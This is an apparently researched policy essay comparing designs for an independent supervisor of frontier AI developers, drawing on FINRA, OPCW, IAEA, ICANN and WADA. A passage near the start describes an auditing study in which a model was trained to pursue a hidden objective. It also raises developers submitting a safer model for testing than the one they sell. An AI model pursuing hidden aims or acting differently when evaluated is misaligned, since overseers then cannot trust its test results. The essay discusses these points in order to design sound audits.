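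Re-checks are harder to apply to AI. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree in good faith because one is better at drawing out dangerous behaviour, whereas engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. Evaluators offered a bonus for matching the second team might learn to run only the standard tests. The body could instead give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and three of four teams discovered it.

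Factories in the experiment knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner for the day. A developer could similarly submit a more cautious version of a model than the one it later sells, so the body would need to retest models unannounced after release. Honest reports would change developers' behaviour only if somebody punished the failures they revealed, as Gujarat's regulator did with the worst polluters.

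### Seats on the board

Assigning auditors fairly achieves little if developers control the board that writes the tests. Thomas takes as a model FINRA's split of 12 public governors to 10 from industry, which comes from its 2024 board list. That list also gave the chief executive a seat. By August 2026, FINRA listed only 11 public seats, half the board, and the chair worked for a brokerage. FINRA's rules still allow this, because *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires only that public governors outnumber industry ones.

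A public governor cannot have a current material business relationship with a brokerage, but may have had one in the past. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. People with this experience know where a firm might hide problems, but they may also be quicker to see the industry's side. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", where changing conflicts of interest among the public members gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. A statute for AI could fix the size of the independent majority and count anyone who has worked for a developer in the past five years as an industry governor.

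Thomas wants developers to elect the industry's governors jointly, but accepts that each founding company may need its own seat at first for political reasons. Joint elections are easier for a bloc to control when there are few voters. If six companies fill five seats and each company casts one vote per seat, any four that cooperate can win all five. Cumulative voting would help because each company could give all five of its votes to one candidate. Two smaller companies could then always secure a seat by pooling their ten votes out of 30.

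FINRA has a simpler solution for its much larger membership. It reserves three board seats for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones, and each group elects its own governors. An AI board could reserve seats for smaller developers and for developers of open-weight models.

Under Thomas's rule, both the industry governors and the independent governors must approve each new independent governor. If the rule also applied to reappointment, independent governors who wanted a second term would have a reason not to annoy developers. A single long term with no reappointment would remove that reason.

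### How well FINRA has policed brokers

FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public files to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. FINRA could have barred more of them. But outsiders could measure the problem only because firms have to report misconduct and FINRA publishes it. No comparable public record exists for AI developers.

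Brokers can ask FINRA's arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint from that record. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who succeeded were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's own board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given it credible warnings about Stanford, but its examiners had worried that his certificates of deposit fell outside their jurisdiction. The SEC, which has no industry seats, had suspected Stanford since the 1990s and did not stop the fraud either. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on one supervisor than it is evidence that private supervisors are worse than public ones. Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach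 Us*, similarly concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

### Jobs, shares and secondments

An evaluator at a consortium could often earn more at a developer, and the prospect of a job there could bias their evaluations. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that rating agency analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before they moved.

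The prospect of an outside job does not always make people lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. Those lawyers were impressing firms that defend companies, whereas the analysts were grading their future employers. The most important restriction is therefore a ban on evaluators joining companies whose models they have recently tested. Because an evaluator might test every major AI developer within two years, the ban could exclude them from all of those companies at once, and the body would have to pay them well while they waited.

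The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and let donors to evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, then gets a job offer from her while testing the developer's model.

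Shares are a particular problem because former employees often cannot sell them for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The body could bar such people from working on their former employer's models until they have sold their shares.

Thomas would also have the body borrow staff from developers to help draft rules and keep its expertise up to date. A borrowed employee might help write a test that their employer's next model has to pass, or take details of a competitor's model back to their employer. Borrowed staff should therefore advise only on methods, and should not see confidential results or decide what counts as passing.

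### Guaranteed access to models

A developer can also influence evaluators by deciding whether to invite them back, and Bak-Coleman says the Forum's conditions cannot address this. Evaluators' access to a model also affects what they can find. In the Anthropic experiment, the three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would.

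The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a right to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. To protect secrets, developers could require auditors to work on site and restrict the notes they take. Such limits are sensible for model weights, which spies would want to steal, but a developer could also use them to slow an unwelcome audit. A private supervisor would need at least the same right of access, and a quick way to settle disputes over security rules.

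If there is no statute, the Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that companies commit to several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally.

### Who pays for what

The same article also proposes separating three functions that most plans put in one body. The work of writing specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would get no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's experience of classified research with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

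It makes sense to fund testing tools with industry money and specifications with outside money, since a company that pays for a tool can do less damage than one that pays for the definition of passing. But money from outside the industry is hard to find. Government funding gives politicians influence over the body, and many philanthropists interested in AI safety have investments in AI. A compulsory levy on companies might protect specifications about as well as outside money, because a company that cannot reduce or withhold its payment has little leverage.

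The rate of Thomas's levy on computing power depends on the number of engineers N, their annual pay w, overheads as a share of pay h, and the spending subject to the levy S:

rate = N × w × (1 + h) ÷ S

Paying 200 engineers $1 million each would cost $200 million. Overheads of 50%, for managers, lawyers, secure offices and some computing, would bring the total to $300 million, a little less than the PCAOB's 2026 budget. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. At the low end of Alphabet's forecast, the two companies would together spend about $375 billion, and a levy of 0.08% on that spending would cover the whole budget.

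Capital spending is only a rough substitute for spending on computing, and Amazon's includes warehouses. If only a fifth of the total counted, the rate would have to be 0.4%. Running large tests could also cost far more than the allowance for overheads. Even so, a 1% levy on that fifth would raise $750 million. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed voluntary fund, with a rate of 0.05%, would raise about $188 million from the full $375 billion, which is less than the engineers' pay.

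Thomas argues that such a levy would dilute any single developer's influence, because everyone who buys computing power would contribute. That is only partly true, since Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power. The levy would also have to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, or Google would contribute nothing when it trains its own models.

### Certifiers, a clearinghouse or insurance

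Other reformers think they can prevent capture without a single supervisor. Of their alternatives, competing licensed certifiers (the IVOs of the FRONTIER Act) have made the most political progress. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that California's SB 813 failed this session, but that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five certifiers, whose approval would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

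The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) defends this model by arguing that each certifier would build a track record and that no developer would want a slow, incompetent or expensive one. But a certifier can be quick, competent, cheap and lenient, and developers have no obvious reason to avoid such a certifier. If a certificate also helps developers in court, leniency becomes more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

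A clearinghouse would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pool fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, except that the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not join. Officials could also send a strict auditor to a company they disliked. Assigning auditors at random, by public draw or with software like Gujarat's, would guard against both political interference and capture.

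The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, has republished the AI Frontiers essay, which argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money on the claims. LawAI adds that an insurer covering many companies has a reason to invest in safety that no single company would pay for, just as a fire insurer gains when one fireproof house protects its neighbours.

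Insurers have an incentive to limit the risks they cover, but only up to the amount they can lose. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and its premium might reflect only 1% of the danger. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose their money if a defined disaster happened, though the amount available to cover losses would still be limited.

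Insurance is also unlikely to work unless courts can hold developers liable for harm, according to Weil and Arnold's (2025) comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are pulling back because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards exist. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier companies insure each other through a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents with the companies' own money at stake. The companies know the technology, but they would again be judging one another.

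| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What a lenient evaluator risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed certifiers | Developer | Developer | Licence and reputation |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Pooled industry fees | Accreditation |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | The insurer's own capital |
| Thomas's SRO | The body uses its own staff | Levy on computing | Sanctions from the supervising agency |

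These schemes could work together. An insurer needs test results to set a premium, and a clearinghouse could supply evaluators independent of the developer. For dangers too large to insure, random assignment and re-checks look more useful than financial incentives, because they can expose a lenient evaluator before a disaster.

### Would large developers write rules against their rivals?

Smaller companies and developers of open models fear a different kind of capture, in which large developers welcome strict rules because their competitors find them harder to meet. Cohere raised this concern when it complained about a "cartel".

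The fear that supervision will favor large developers is reasonable. Much of the cost of an audit is fixed, so a $5 million audit might take 0.05% of one company's $10 billion annual AI budget but 5% of another's $100 million budget. Large developers can also propose their existing practices as standards, which they could then meet at no extra cost. Some rules would exclude open models without mentioning them. For example, if every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could publish model weights, because developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

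One reply to the complaint about cost is to exempt smaller companies from the expensive duties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed certifiers would assess only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These thresholds answer most of the complaint, but a laboratory that spent billions of dollars and sold nothing would escape both duties, however dangerous its models were.

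Thomas takes nearly the opposite approach and would include start-ups that train frontier models, so that they have a vote. Thomas argues that taking part costs very little compared with computing at that scale. That is probably right for anyone training a model with 10^26 operations, but a vote gives a company little influence if the others can always outvote it, so reserved seats or cumulative voting matter.

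Thomas also expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, since enforcing any given rule will always benefit some company. This should make lax enforcement less likely, but small competitors also fear this pressure from rivals. Appeals to the agency and the courts would help protect them, as would requiring the body to publish what each new rule is likely to cost companies of different sizes.

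Strict rules for open models can address real risks, even though competitors may also push for them to gain an advantage. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair a flaw in copies it no longer controls. A fair rule would depend on how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act moves toward this standard by counting help with weapons only if that help is not otherwise publicly available.

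Thomas would have the supervising agency write the rules for businesses that deploy open-weight models. The agency could also test the models at public expense. This would keep rival developers from writing these rules, but it would give the job to an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

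## Independent bodies compared with international organisations run by governments

A supervisor with authority in only one country cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model in another. There are two main ways to supervise developers across borders. Governments could create and control an intergovernmental organisation, or several governments could each give authority to the same independent body.

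### How states control an international organisation

In an international organisation run by governments, each member state typically has one vote in an assembly that meets once a year, and a smaller council of states makes most decisions between meetings. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that council has 35 members.

A few states have a veto in some international organisations. The UN Security Council set up a team in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, Syria's ally Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, and it closed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives no state a veto, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff take over the job. An international AI agency could avoid this problem by giving no state a veto,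 though the most powerful states might then refuse to join.

States usually pay dues under a formula that charges the largest economies most. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid American dues. The OPCW's head planned to pause operations in December to take stock. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States had also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

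The loss of American funding may not be an attempt to influence the inspectors. Kenny and Collinson's *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* points out that many international organisations lost American money in the 2025 fiscal year. An administration that cuts so widely is probably not targeting one finding. But whatever the motive, inspectors find less when they lose funding.

Member states can also dismiss the head of an international organisation. In 2002 José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty while the US moved towards war. The US accused him of mismanagement and threatened to stop paying its dues, and in April the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get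 his job back.

Finally, a state can leave. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and a month later announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

A government can put pressure on a body it never joined. The US is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but American sanctions left the court's president unable to use her credit cards, according to *ICC President Says Her Credit Cards Were Shut Off* (Monnin, 2026). Sanctions would work just as well on the staff of a private consortium.

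Governments that run an international organisation do not always determine its technical findings. In March 2003, with the US about to invade Iraq, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The US opposed his reappointment two years later but gave up after finding too little support. ElBaradei kept his job despite American opposition, while Bustani lost his, mostly because other governments backed ElBaradei but not Bustani.

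Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer CERN, the European physics laboratory, as another encouraging case. Its member states pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Large contributors have occasionally tried to gain influence in proportion to their payments, but have mostly failed. However, governments have much less reason to interfere with particle physics than with AI.

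### What only states can do

The governments with the most influence over an AI agency would also have the most at stake. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and both governments see them as a source of national power. An agency that relied on American dues would have to report that an American company's best model was too dangerous to release, perhaps while a Chinese competitor was catching up.

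One argument for a state-run body is that only governments can agree to inspections of each other's AI companies. A private consortium cannot enter a laboratory in China, and China has little reason to admit one whose members include American developers. Only the Chinese government can order a Chinese company to let inspectors in, and it would probably want the same access to American companies in return. The OPCW is the best evidence that such an agreement can work, since by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared, including those of Russia and the US.

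However, states may not use the strongest powers a treaty gives them. Any OPCW member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. A treaty also cannot physically keep inspectors in a country that wants them out, as North Korea showed. It mainly makes refusal riskier, because other states can treat the refusal as a breach and respond together. For AI, the most obvious response is to cut off the country's supply of chips.

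### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier models, check that countries and companies followed them, and help to share the benefits of AI. Sharing benefits is modelled on the work of the IAEA, which has 178 member states and promotes peaceful nuclear energy as well as inspecting it.

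The agency would grow in stages. Government testing institutes would evaluate new models and share their methods, and states would agree on common standards at AI summits. Monitoring would start with checks on whether companies had published what they promised. Later, inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. The challenges would not reveal the content of a chip's work. Visits to data centres would come last. Belfield expects this to be slow, since the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

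A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency its power. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards. Many of the steps in making these chips can be done by only one to three companies, whereas comparable nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

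Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. Some critics say governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on nuclear weapons, and Belfield replies that testing will supply the evidence. Others say the IAEA has failed, but most assessments judge it a success. The most serious criticism is that nobody can inspect software as they inspect uranium. Belfield concedes this for a finished model but not for its training, which could use 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. That reply holds only if dangerous models need sites this large. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many locations, would weaken the scheme.

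Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Excluding China would remove much of the case for a state-run body, which was that states could bind their rivals. China could still regain access to chips by complying, but this would be an incentive only while it needed foreign chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model takes less computing power than training one, so foreign chips may remain a source of leverage for some years,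 but probably not for decades.

Control of chips would also give the US control over much of the agency. The Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports to compliant countries but apparently wouldn't oblige anyone to sell. The US could therefore still punish a country that the agency had cleared, much as it used export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

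Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium would act as an intermediary between developers, outside evaluators and governments. They named six outside evaluators in a list they did not present as complete. Several of the six worked on the same dangers, such as deception.

The consortium would certify evaluators for particular risks and assign each one the tests it did best. It would also set the price of each kind of test, so it could pay more for tests that evaluators neglected. Only a few evaluators could hold a certificate for each risk, which should make them compete on quality. Fixing prices and limiting the number of evaluators would normally risk an antitrust case, so the scheme might need an exemption. Limiting certificates could also protect established evaluators from better newcomers.

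When an evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would warn other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share newly discovered software flaws. It could then coordinate a response, such as a pause in training similar models. Separate national supervisors would find this hard to do quickly.

Funding was the least settled part. Developers could pay evaluators, who would pass part of the money to the consortium as dues. Governments could fund the consortium, perhaps under CERN's system, or it could mix public and private money.

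An independent consortium has a simpler route to a mandate than an organisation run by governments. Each government would require developers to have certified evaluators test a model before release, perhaps with separate certificates for biological and cyber risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this to Quality Assurance International, a private body that certifies organic food for several governments. A government can let uncertified food into its market, but it cannot put the body's label on that food. Similarly, a government could allow the release of a model that failed its tests but could not make the consortium say that the model had passed.

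Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also has a limit. A country can turn away falsely labelled vegetables that its neighbour accepts, but a dangerous model released in one country can harm people everywhere, so the consortium would need far more governments to take part. It would also have no authority over a state that trained models in secret.

They feared that the consortium might become a lobby for its members, lack any means of enforcement or fall behind the technology. They suggested that if it lacked wide support at first, it could begin with standards alone, or with a trial involving supportive evaluators and at least one willing developer, but warned that such a narrow start might also fail. They also conceded that a national consortium would be easier to set up and could have more power to enforce its decisions. The American proposals of 2026 were all for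 national bodies.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed instead that governments fund a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to research safe AI and build defences against systems that escape human control. He wanted the laboratories to be nonprofits because commercial pressure encourages companies to cut corners, and he wanted them in several countries because a single government might use the results to dominate others. Having several laboratories would also prevent hackers or a power-hungry leader from taking over the whole effort at once.

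These laboratories would develop AI, not supervise the companies that do, so the network is not an alternative to a consortium. But its structure could be useful for supervision. If evaluators in three countries tested the same model, no single government could suppress the result. However, each extra laboratory with access to a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them.

### ICANN and the .xxx dispute

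The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the best-known case of a private body that outgrew its government mandate. This Californian nonprofit, founded in 1998, decides which endings internet addresses can have, such as .com and .org, and who runs them. For its first 18 years, the US Commerce Department could control ICANN because it did much of this work under a contract with the department and needed the department's approval for every change to the master list of endings.

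In June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate with ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites. American religious groups campaigned against .xxx. In August Michael Gallagher, a Commerce Department official, wrote to ICANN that the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails of concern, and asked for more time to consider objections. Gallagher did not threaten ICANN, but his department held ICANN's contract and could have kept .xxx off the list of domain endings. ICANN delayed, and its board rejected agreements with ICM in 2006 and 2007.

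Other governments objected too, so American pressure may not have been decisive. ICM took the case to an independent panel of three arbitrators, which ruled two to one in February 2010 that the board had already found that .xxx met its criteria, and that its change of mind was inconsistent with neutral, objective and fair policy. The ruling was only advisory, but ICANN approved .xxx in March 2011. The Obama administration disagreed with the approval but did not block it. The review process worked, but the approval came almost six years after the first vote, by which time a frontier model would be long obsolete.

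In 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role overseeing ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation replaced it. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, after a judge rejected four American states' last-minute attempt to stop the handover. Groups representing the internet's technical bodies, businesses and users gained the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Governments mainly give advice, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice if 60% of directors vote to do so.

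ICANN has since resisted at least one government. When Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains after the 2022 invasion, ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. But it is still subject to the law of California, where it is incorporated. In April 2020 the state's attorney general urged it to block the sale of the company that runs .org, and it did so two weeks later. Many nonprofits had also opposed the sale, so the attorney general was not the only influence.

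An AI consortium could not easily repeat ICANN's history. ICANN's decisions take effect because almost every network uses the same list, whereas an AI model would keep working even if a consortium refused to certify it. ICANN also became independent because US officials chose to give up control, which they are much less likely to do with a body that knows the hacking abilities of every frontier model.

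### The World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, is closer to a consortium with several mandates. It is a private foundation. Governments and the Olympic movement each appoint half its board and pay half its core funding. Sports bodies make its rules compulsory for athletes, and governments support the rules through a separate treaty.

The current dispute began with 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a banned heart drug before the Tokyo Olympics. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) did not appeal. When journalists revealed this in 2024, American officials and athletes accused WADA of favouring China. WADA appointed a Swiss prosecutor, who found the decision not to appeal reasonable and saw no favouritism, but this did not satisfy the critics.

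Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts unpaid US dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) at $11.4 million for 2024 to 2026, the first $3.6 million withheld under President Biden. In February 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, President Trump signed a law that stops payment until outside experts audit WADA and show that its leaders are carrying out their duties. WADA rejected the demand for an audit, according to WTOP (2026).

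Under WADA's statutes, a country that has not paid for the previous year automatically loses its seats on the board and the executive committee, Global Times reported. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a proposal to also ban officials of non-paying governments from major sporting events. The American representative had led the executive committee's rejection of that idea in 2024, but by 2026 the US had no representative on the committee. WADA denied that the committee was about to discuss a ban and said the matter was for its full board, which would not meet until November, according to GMA Network's *WADA delays decision on banning national leaders from sporting events*. No ban was publicly known by early December.

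American dues are the largest from any one country but, as Front Office Sports noted, only a small part of WADA's budget. WADA's president said in February that its finances were very stable. Its own risk committee now considers finances its biggest risk, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026). One reason is that the Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA can lose two dollars for every dollar a government doesn't pay. The American dues for 2026 were almost $4 million, so WADA could lose nearly $8 million, about 15% of that year's budget. It has already cut research grants and left jobs vacant. Russia has not paid either, which it blames on sanctions and banks.

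The US has withheld money for three years but has obtained neither the audit it wants nor a reversal of the decision on the swimmers. WADA's independence has held so far, though losing the money has somewhat hampered its work. An audit is a more defensible demand than a different test result, so this is not a clear case of political interference. A consortium for AI might be less able to resist such pressure. WADA had a powerful partner in the International Olympic Committee, which made Salt Lake City's 2034 Winter Games conditional on American respect for WADA's authority. AI has no equivalent of the Olympics, and the US is much more important to AI than to swimming.

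### One body with several mandates

Several governments could each pass a law requiring a certificate from the same body, without a treaty to create it. Shipping already works this way. More than 100 governments have authorised Lloyd's Register, a private organisation, to inspect ships for them. Shipping is an incomplete model, though, because shipowners choose and pay their inspectors. RINA, a competitor of Lloyd's Register, had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke up off France in 1999, and a French court later convicted RINA over the pollution.

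Each government would want some control over the body's decisions, and American law would require it. If any government could veto a rule for every country, the body would be as easy to block as the Security Council. Each veto should therefore apply only in the country that uses it. If the US government overruled the body and allowed a model to be released in the United States, the model would still need a certificate in Japan or Britain, and the evaluators' findings would be the same everywhere.

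Separate mandates would also limit what one government could gain by leaving. An American developer would still need certificates to sell in the other countries, and those sales may bring in too much revenue to give up. The EU made the International Accounting Standards Board change a rule in 2008 because the board depended on the EU's support, and a body with several large markets behind it would depend less on any one of them. But the US could retaliate in ways the EU could not. It could forbid developers to send unreleased models to evaluators abroad, or threaten other countries with tariffs, as Trump did in August 2025 over digital rules that he said harmed American companies.

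A body's funding is easier to protect. If a body loses a share *s* of its income and has saved *r* years of spending, it can continue unchanged for *r*/*s* years. After losing a quarter of its income, as the OPCW has, a body with six months of savings would last two years. It would need a year of savings to last through a hostile four-year presidency. If a country that supplied 60% of the income stopped paying, six months of savings would last ten months. A levy on companies would help only if every participating government collected it, since most spending on computing power is American.

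A single government has a different kind of leverage over each of these bodies:

| Body | Who governs it | Who pays | What one powerful government can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPCW | States | States | Withhold dues, lobby to dismiss the head |
| International AI Agency (proposed) | States | Unsettled | Withhold chips |
| ICANN | Mostly technical, business and user groups | Fees on internet names | Use the law where it is incorporated |
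| WADA | Governments and sports bodies equally | Governments and sports bodies equally | Withhold dues, which may also cost matching funds |
| 2023 consortium (proposed) | Mixed membership | Unsettled | Stop requiring its certificates |

### Recognising each other's tests

Governments could take a smaller step and accept each other's test results, while each decides for itself which models to allow. Developers would like this because they would not have to repeat similar tests in a dozen countries. Belfield describes an existing network of government testing institutes from ten countries and the EU, whose members could specialise, with one concentrating on biological risks, for example, and another on how models work internally.

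Aviation regulators have long relied on each other's certifications. Other countries had largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 Max, so they shared the American regulator's mistake. But they could still ground the aircraft themselves, and after the second crash, in March 2019, China and then the EU did so before the US.

Government testers in several countries could therefore check each other without any private body. When American officials paused public reports from the Commerce Department's testing centre, the British institute could still publish its own findings. This arrangement is probably the strongest alternative to a consortium for anyone who mainly worries that one government will suppress results. It depends on other governments having access to the models, which developers currently grant voluntarily.

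A private American supervisor would find recognition harder to get. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry decide international standards. They have reason to be reluctant, because under Thomas's plan foreign developers would have to obey the American body's rules without a vote, and in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Allies might accept the body's test results more readily if their own institutes took part in the tests. WADA has just adopted a similar safeguard for future Olympics, which will restrict the host country's anti-doping organisation from planning tests and choosing which athletes to test.

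### The UN panel and the Paris Call

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much weaker than any of these designs. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. The members are experts who serve as individuals and write reports for governments on the risks and benefits of AI. They have no right to examine unreleased models and no authority over developers, and military AI is outside their remit. The panel cannot test models itself, but it could help governments agree on which dangers a supervisor should test for.

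Both states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call has the mixed membership of a consortium, but no body to carry out its promises and no mandate to enforce them.

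## Who the body would answer to

The safeguards described so far make it hard for governments and companies to control a supervisor, but they also make its mistakes hard to correct. A board that chooses its own members could be too cautious, too lenient or incompetent for a decade, and voters would have no way to replace it.

Accountability is the duty to give reasons for decisions and to face consequences if the reasons are poor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part answerability and argues that it achieves little without the second. It describes the name on a record of who approved a risky model as "decoration" if the record can never change anything.

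A body can be held accountable without anyone controlling its individual decisions. A judge has to publish reasons, a higher court can reverse the ruling, and a legislature can remove a judge who takes bribes, but a minister may not tell the judge how to rule. Similarly, legislators could question a consortium's board about a model it refused to approve, and change the law if they disliked the answer, without telling the board what to decide.

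### The democratic objection

Testing cannot settle how much danger people should accept in return for a model's benefits. In a democracy, that choice belongs to people whom voters can replace. A consortium's board should not make it, however expert its members are, because voters could not remove them. Roberts relied on similar reasoning in *Slaughter*.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) applies the objection to companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin answers that nobody elected him to make that choice. A consortium's governors would also be unelected. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. These figures show broad support for supervision, but they don't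 measure how much risk people would accept or whom they would trust to decide.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar case in a series of articles for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) argues that "democratic institutions answerable to the public" should write the rules for AI, and calls for an expert federal agency. By July Wheeler was willing to let companies help write standards, but Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) says that governments and civil society must also take part and that somebody must enforce the result. Wheeler's precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignored its standards faced blacklisting in financial markets.

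The Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September meets neither condition. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

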